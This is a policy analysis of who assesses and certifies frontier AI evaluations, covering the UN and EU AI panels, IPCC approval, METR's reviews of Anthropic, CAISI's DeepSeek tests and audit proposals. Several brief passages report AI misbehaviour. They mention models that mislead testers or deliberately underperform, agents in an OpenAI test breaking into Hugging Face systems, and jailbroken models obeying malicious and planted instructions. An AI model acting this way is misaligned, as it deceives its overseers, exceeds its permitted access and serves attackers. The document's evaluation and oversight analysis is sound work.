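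In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the panel and the related talks on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of regulating technologies that she said will determine economic and strategic competition.

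The panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The American objection still has some merit, because an assessment sent to every government can influence what those governments regulate.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, as did Tunisia. Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee. He said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. A single vote covered the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the other 39.

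The two countries that objected to the panel were disputing who should judge the evidence, before the panel had judged any. Their objections had little effect on its membership. The United States voted against the panel, but two Americans sit on it because members serve in a personal capacity.

Britain's representative asked the new members of the UN's AI panel to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. The panel had no existing procedure to build on. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes this to a dispute between governments. Developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance, and richer countries strongly opposed allowing any. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution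 and left the panel to write its own rules.

### What forty experts agreed about testing

The preliminary report, published in July, has the panel's "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". This wording could describe agreement among 39 of 40 members or 25 of 40, whereas European standards bodies attach percentages to the word "consensus".

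*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that the panel played down its disagreements. The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its report doesn't give a threshold for consensus or explain how the panel treats minority views. Members have to disclose their interests, but the researchers found no published declarations. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which makes the omission harder to defend.

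On AI evaluation, the United Nations report is blunt. It calls evaluation and measurement "critically underdeveloped" and describes six problems:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to public tests.
- Many tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a very capable model from a better one.
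- Models can mislead the people testing them.
- Models may recognise a test and perform worse on it deliberately, which would hide a dangerous ability.
- Methods for testing agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are immature, and several agents together can cause problems that a test of one agent would miss.

The panel sees promise in tests where a model carries out a task in a changing environment, in methods for examining a model's internal workings, and in monitoring after release. It also says evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. It calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

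Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relies on the kind of evidence it has just criticised. The panel's claims about rapid progress rest on benchmark scores and on an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The criticism is only partly fair, since the report cites METR, an independent evaluator, for task lengths. It is stronger for benchmarks. The panel reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A page later it warns that models can memorise answers, but it doesn't say how much of this rise memorisation might explain.

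The two international panels agree about most of this, but they are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel's statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill comes from that report. The statement may well be correct, but a government that treated it as the finding of two separate panels would be counting it twice.

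Some of the panel's agreements are also more political than its mandate suggests. The report calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. In February, the United States had disputed whether the UN should have such a role, but the report includes no opposing view on the proposal.

Even a panel's definitions can favor one side of a dispute. The UN panel's report defines AI systems, broadly, as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this leaves out the people who design and train them, so an attempt at neutrality obscures who is accountable. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. That weakens his case somewhat, since a careful reader would find both passages.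 But governments tend to copy definitions into laws, and they are less likely to copy the passage on design and deployment, which is a bullet point on page 38.

### Disagreeing about the question

In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an evaluation that had gone badly wrong. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control over AI nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This is a careful way to report a dispute about probabilities, but the announcement also states, much less carefully, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

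Three of the Umeå critics returned to the subject in October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They report that, according to the brief, some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, others think them highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. Their main complaint is that the panel treated the break-in mostly as a failure to align the model and gave too little weight to corporate oversight and liability. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. They add that holding companies liable for misbehaviour would not depend on a contested forecast about catastrophe.

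The critics exaggerate how far the panel ignored this. Its announcement gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training and deployment. But the critics have found a real weakness in the formula "some experts think this, others think that", which can record different answers to the panel's question but not the objection that the panel should have asked a different one.

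### An alert that needs only suspicion

The EU's scientific panel advises on enforcing the AI Act, so its opinions can have legal consequences. The European Commission selects the members for their expertise. The Act requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests are public. The four members of the UN panel who work for technology companies could not serve on it. This rule makes the EU panel more impartial, but it leaves out people who know firsthand how companies build and test frontier models.

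The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model.

An alert must include reasons, but the standard is suspicion, which is much easier to agree on than proof. Members who disagreed about whether the invented trial had shown an effect could still agree that a result of 15 points was reason to suspect one. A mistaken alert also does fairly little harm, because it leads to an investigation and does not itself take a model off the market.

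Under the regulation *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members of the European Union's panel adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the panel's secretariat and with its agreement. This gives the secretariat a veto over procedure, which the UN panel's secretariat does not have. The rules must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.

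Treating silence as approval would be a poor way to approve an alert, though it is sensible for minutes or a meeting date. A member who agrees, a member too busy to write up her doubts, and a member who has not opened the email would all count as approving. If everyone voted at once, as FDA committees do, the Commission would learn whether nearly all of the panel or barely half suspected a problem.

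### Line by line

Governments have far more say over wording at the IPCC. Scientists write the long chapters of each assessment, and delegates from the member governments then meet to approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict their chapters, which the delegates cannot rewrite.

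The best-known dispute over this procedure took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve a summary on ways to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The draft included figures that sorted countries by income and showed how fast emissions had grown in upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil. Several developing countries objected. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the existing climate treaty divided countries into developed and developing. Figures sorted by income could support demands that the richer developing countries do more. The delegates removed the figures from the summary, though not from the full report.

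Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, in some cases because one or two countries disliked a sentence. He accepted that the delegates were defending their countries' interests, as their governments expected, but he objected to a procedure that asked people with such interests to edit a scientific text.

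Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the assessment, had more sympathy for the governments. They argued in the journal *Science* that the way scientists present data can have political implications. The scientists could have sorted countries by region or by emissions per person instead of by income, and each choice would have made different countries look responsible.

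The same kind of choice arises in AI evaluations. Suppose one country has two models that comply with 2% and 30% of dangerous requests, and another has two that comply with 15% and 17%. Both countries average 16%, but a list of individual models would show that the first country has both the safest and the most dangerous. The first country's delegate would probably prefer the averages, and she could defend them without disputing any of the numbers.

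The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments find it hard to dismiss a text they have approved. In 2021 every IPCC member government, including those of the large oil exporters, accepted the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A similar statement on AI would be more useful to a regulator than the UN panel's broad consensus, which binds nobody outside the panel. The delegates' questions can also expose sentences that only a specialist would understand.

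However, approval favours text that no government objects to. Readers of the 2014 summary could tell that figures were missing only by comparing it with the full report. Approval also takes time. IPCC assessments run on cycles of six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UK's AI Security Institute took less than a month to revise its estimate of what Claude Mythos Preview could do, so findings about a particular model would be obsolete long before delegates finished approving them. The IPCC's method would better suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether developers should be the only people testing their own models.

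### A council that could overrule the experts

While the UN was still drafting its resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise between the IPCC's procedure and complete independence. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report, with help from four working groups. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve the choice of experts and the finished report.

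The experts' text would stand unless the council amended it, and each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds majority. These rules were meant to win governments' support without waiting for all of them to agree. Morse and colleagues point out that an annual report leaves no time for the IPCC's kind of consensus.

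If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27. In Berlin, a few countries had the income figures removed, which they could not have done under this rule. But because the finished report also needs 27 votes, any 14 states could block it. They could not rewrite a finding, but they could threaten to block the report unless others agreed to change the finding.

A large bloc might be able to change the text without making threats. The 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated make up 69% of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, they would have about 28 seats, just enough for the two-thirds majority needed to amend any sentence. These countries disagree about many things, and the proposal would reserve some seats for each region and encourage the election of leading AI countries. But a two-thirds rule doesn't protect against an interest that most governments share,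 such as attracting investment from AI companies.

The proposal also lacks an important IPCC safeguard. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, whereas 27 states on the council could overrule the experts on a point of fact. States could add footnotes, and so could advisory councils of companies and civil society groups if their members were unanimous, but the proposal doesn't provide for a footnote from an expert whose finding the council had changed.

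Morse and colleagues defend the council by comparing it with the governing bodies of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, where elected states oversee highly technical work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those bodies approve rules and budgets. States have a good claim to vote on how safe a reactor must be, but that claim doesn't extend to whether a test found an effect.

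A council also probably would not have won over the United States, the government that objected most. The United States opposed the panel because it thought the UN should not be assessing AI in this way, and a council of UN member states would have given it another reason to object.

The UN created a panel of 40 experts but no council. If governments ever add one, the most useful part of the Oxford plan may be that the working groups would publish their own reports during the year, without a council vote. Readers could then compare the experts' findings with the annual report and see which sentences the governments had changed.

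## Who signs off frontier model evaluations now?

The company that built a model usually decides whether the model's tests are good enough to justify releasing it. Government panels mostly assess AI as a whole rather than particular models. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York impose duties on frontier developers, but none of them requires outside approval before a release.

Several bodies confirm part of what a certificate could cover. The table matches each body with the closest of the four things that could be certified: the evaluator, the method, the result and the decision.

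| Body | Nearest object | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Decision | The company's own overseers did not hold up the release |
| Anthropic, under its safety policy | Decision | The company believes it has or has not met its own threshold |
| UK and US government institutes | Result | The model behaved this way in the institute's tests |
| METR, a third-party evaluator | Result | The developer's claim does or does not fit the records METR saw |
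| EU AI Office | Result and decision | The model does or does not comply with the AI Act |

No body in the table accredits evaluators or certifies a test method for others to use.

### Sign-off inside the company

In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee. The chair was Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who also judged SafeBench. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Nakasone counts as a political member because he had led US Cyber Command. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major new models.

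Kolter described the committee's main power to Fortune (2025) as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever done so. He later testified about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back.

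The campaigners found this encouraging but still doubted that OpenAI's non-profit parent oversees the company independently enough. The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may ask only for delays that managers would accept anyway. Kolter did not say which models he meant or what was wrong with them. In late 2025 the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board, so they shared responsibility for the business that would bear the cost of any delay they requested.

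Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation specified that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's announcement confirmed Kolter as the committee's chair and did not list the other members.

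Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. The foundation praised both his government experience and his technical judgment, so he fits both categories of panel member. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part in any of the centre's model evaluations or its work on OpenAI. This strict rule means the centre loses an experienced evaluator's help with the subject he knows best.

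The committee members who approve a release are people inside the organisation. OpenAI publishes a safety framework, but outsiders don't see the committee's reasons, so they can't tell whether the committee applied a fixed rule or used its discretion.

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning, in periodic risk reports. The August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviews part of the assessment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one.

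A company's staff can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Rules that apply only at release don't cover this kind of use, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with METR.

### Government institutes and what their reports leave open

When the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it said that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not declare any system "safe". A published test therefore confirms only what a model did under stated conditions. The institute designs the tests, runs them and interprets the scores, and no outside body routinely checks its work. An outside commentator pointed out the setup error in the GPT-6.2 Astra test, but a less public error might have gone unnoticed.

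The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, so the choice of what to test was partly political.

CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely to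 follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim exaggerates a real lead, since the gap was smaller outside software and cyber tasks. The second goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested the models of one Chinese company, and its results can't show whether a French or Canadian model is dangerous. But they support a narrower warning against giving these DeepSeek models access to important systems without extra protection.

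Technical critics objected to the report as well as the statement. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST in a 2025 essay of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the centre had found no spyware or hidden backdoor in the models. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send data to China. Critics can also argue that the comparison was uneven, because companies usually run closed models behind extra filters, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards its developer trained into it.

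In the centre's defence, an agent that obeys an attacker is dangerous even if nobody planted a backdoor. Many businesses will also run a downloaded model without adding filters, so testing it that way is realistic. One of the American models in the comparison, gpt-oss, was also available to download. Because DeepSeek had released its models, anyone who doubted the 94% figure could try to reproduce it.

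Another measure was harder to separate from politics. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Someone had to decide which narratives to include and which were misleading. Many of those judgments may be easy to defend, but a test confined to one government's narratives can't show which model is less biased overall. The report and Lutnick's statement came out in the same announcement, so readers could easily assume the centre's scientists had endorsed both.

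### Had Anthropic's progress doubled?

METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models were improving at twice the baseline rate. Anthropic's main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches it if its models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

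In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate. Yet METR agreed with the conclusion itself in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It judged whether the conclusion was true separately from whether Anthropic had shown it, and a single yes-or-no certificate would combine the two judgements.

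In August, Anthropic reported that the threshold had still not been met, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

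"Less than 2" correctly describes 1.97, but it suggests a margin that did not exist. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), the true factor would have about a 46% chance of being above 2, or somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that the estimate erred on the high side. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The two sides were much closer on the substance. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic thought a best estimate below the threshold was enough to report that the threshold had not been crossed. METR thought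 the public also needed to know how easily that estimate could be wrong. METR has the better argument, because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, which has to come before the evidence is clear.

### Two baselines and a guess

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did more than check the August report. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

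The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that limitation and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

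METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, and guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. One researcher at Anthropic said that people now tried far more ideas because AI could write the code for an experiment that used to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

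Whether this meets the threshold depends on the baseline. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the policy also compares current progress with what Anthropic would expect now without significant AI help. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

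METR's own figures can support a different conclusion on that second comparison. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and a pace of 2 is only 1.67 times that. Two careful readers could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. The 80% is a guess, so this calculation doesn't show that the threshold was still uncrossed. The first baseline is uncertain too, because METR acknowledged that the period before late 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the recent increase look larger.

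Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could fit with a mere doubling of progress. Better models come from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that amount:

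2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

She then raises the estimate to about 10, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. This is close to 12, but staff voted in the polls with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In its review of the February report, METR had also rejected a more formal staff survey as weak support.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

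The company's reason is credible. If a method doubles the speed of AI research, publishing it would help every competitor and could make the danger worse. But if the method stays unpublished, readers have to trust METR, and METR itself wrote that this requires more trust than would be ideal.

METR took some steps to earn that trust. It accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, published a list of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also admitted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion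 on it and, because it depended on Anthropic's goodwill, could report the change but not prevent it.

Anthropic had even more control over a smaller review a few weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication altogether. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a veto is still a problem because outsiders would probably never hear about a review that a company had blocked.

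The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), welcomed the assessment despite the redactions and backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. That would reverse the usual division of labour on a mixed panel, since politicians would see what the technical evaluators are not allowed to publish, though they would still need an organisation like METR to explain it.

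### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, and its position changed across its filings to the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

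The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. The day before, the company had published a system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) stating that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, not where the company's research is heading.

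Relying on expectations is sensible for an early warning, because by the time a faster trend appears in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. But an outsider cannot check a forecast against company records, as METR could with Anthropic's claims about past progress. Anthropic also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's report, and did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

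Anthropic asked for less evidence in November than in August, which led to a more cautious decision. This may be partly because the audience was different. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so a prospectus is a natural place for warnings. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration did not stop any research. The policy's plan for this stage includes recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone.

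Among these examples, this comes closest to a decision that somebody could certify, because Anthropic published the rule before applying it. But Anthropic also wrote the rule, judged whether it had met the rule, and could change it. The August risk report lists an updated threshold for AI research among recent policy changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, but argues that it should need much better reasons to loosen one it is about to reach.

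### What the law requires

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if it suspects a systemic risk or if the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

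The AI Office can intervene, but developers do not need a licence to release a model. If the office does not intervene, it may have examined the evaluations and found them sound, or it may not have examined them at all. The code of practice asks developers to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, but those evaluators do not approve the release either.

American state laws rely more on disclosure.

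| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Optional, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
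| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53 also requires developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a published report for each new frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This protects the public against invented results, but it would probably do little to stop a developer from describing 1.97 as "less than 2", which is literally true.

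Illinois goes further because its law requires outside checks. The auditor must be independent, but independence doesn't guarantee competence, so much depends on who approves the auditors. If developers can hire any firm that has no financial ties to them, they will be tempted to choose the least demanding one. Requiring a public body to approve firms first would be close to accreditation.

The scope of the audits matters just as much. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework might have found nothing wrong with Anthropic's August report, since the best estimate was below the company's threshold. The auditor would need to see the private version of the report to raise METR's objection, and would need permission to tell the public how close the estimate was to the threshold.

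## Who should certify them?

Illinois will require outside audits, but someone still has to decide who is fit to do them. Researchers, lawyers and legislators have proposed at least four kinds of certifier. The row on licensed verifiers is based on a bill in the US Congress. For insurers and public testers, the last column gives the usual practice in other industries.

| Certifier | Who picks it | Who pays | Access | Who sets acceptable risk | Who hears appeals |
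|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors under an oversight board | Often the developer, but not at the highest level | Undecided, but not the developer at the higher levels | Deeper at each level | Undecided; for now, company policy, law and industry practice | An arbitrator or the board |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Congress in principle, the verifier in practice | Officials and federal courts |
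| Insurers | The developer, from insurers willing to cover it | The developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands | The insurer, through its price | A court, or a rival insurer |
| Public testers | The government | Taxpayers and industry fees | Deep, including the model's internals | The government | A court |

### Auditors, and someone to audit them

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to check developers' safety claims against confidential records, much as accountants check a company's books. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal. The non-profit could inspect an audit by having a second firm repeat it with the same access. Governments would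 approve the standards, and several governments could appoint and remove board members so that no single government controlled the non-profit.

The auditors would examine whole companies, because an audit of one model can be correct and still mislead. For example, the public model may be well guarded while staff use a stronger, unreleased one with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and define four assurance levels by how many such errors an audit can rule out.

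| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Who audits | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, from outside; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Most of what the company says |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Accredited auditors, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
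| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and any internal process | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

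In January 2026 only level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with enough research funding. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but it covered a single question, and Anthropic could drop part of the planned work. Under the proposed rules, an auditor would count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

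A level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers could easily mistake "level 3" for a safety grade, so a certificate would need to show the conclusion next to the level.

The proposal does not specify which standards auditors should hold companies to. Current regulations contain few substantive safety standards, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so an auditor often has little to apply except the company's own policy.

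### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who advised the Stanford audit contest, and Jack Clark, one of its chairs, have argued for "regulatory markets". As AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the idea, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them, and developers must pay one of these organisations for oversight. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep their methods up to date. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such schemes, stresses in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate organisations.

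The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tracking page showed it still in committee in September. The bill would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it.

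A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers after reviewing their proposed methods, and could order a further assessment to check a finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could then ask for a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and could also go to the federal courts in Washington.

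The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves the hardest part, deciding which risks are acceptable, to the verifier. Suppose a model will save 100 lives a year through better medicine, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 50,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 50 a year, so on average the model saves lives. Many people would still refuse to release it, because they think a massacre is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or because the people at risk are not the patients who benefit. A verifier's engineers can try to estimate the probability of an attack, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the public should accept that risk.

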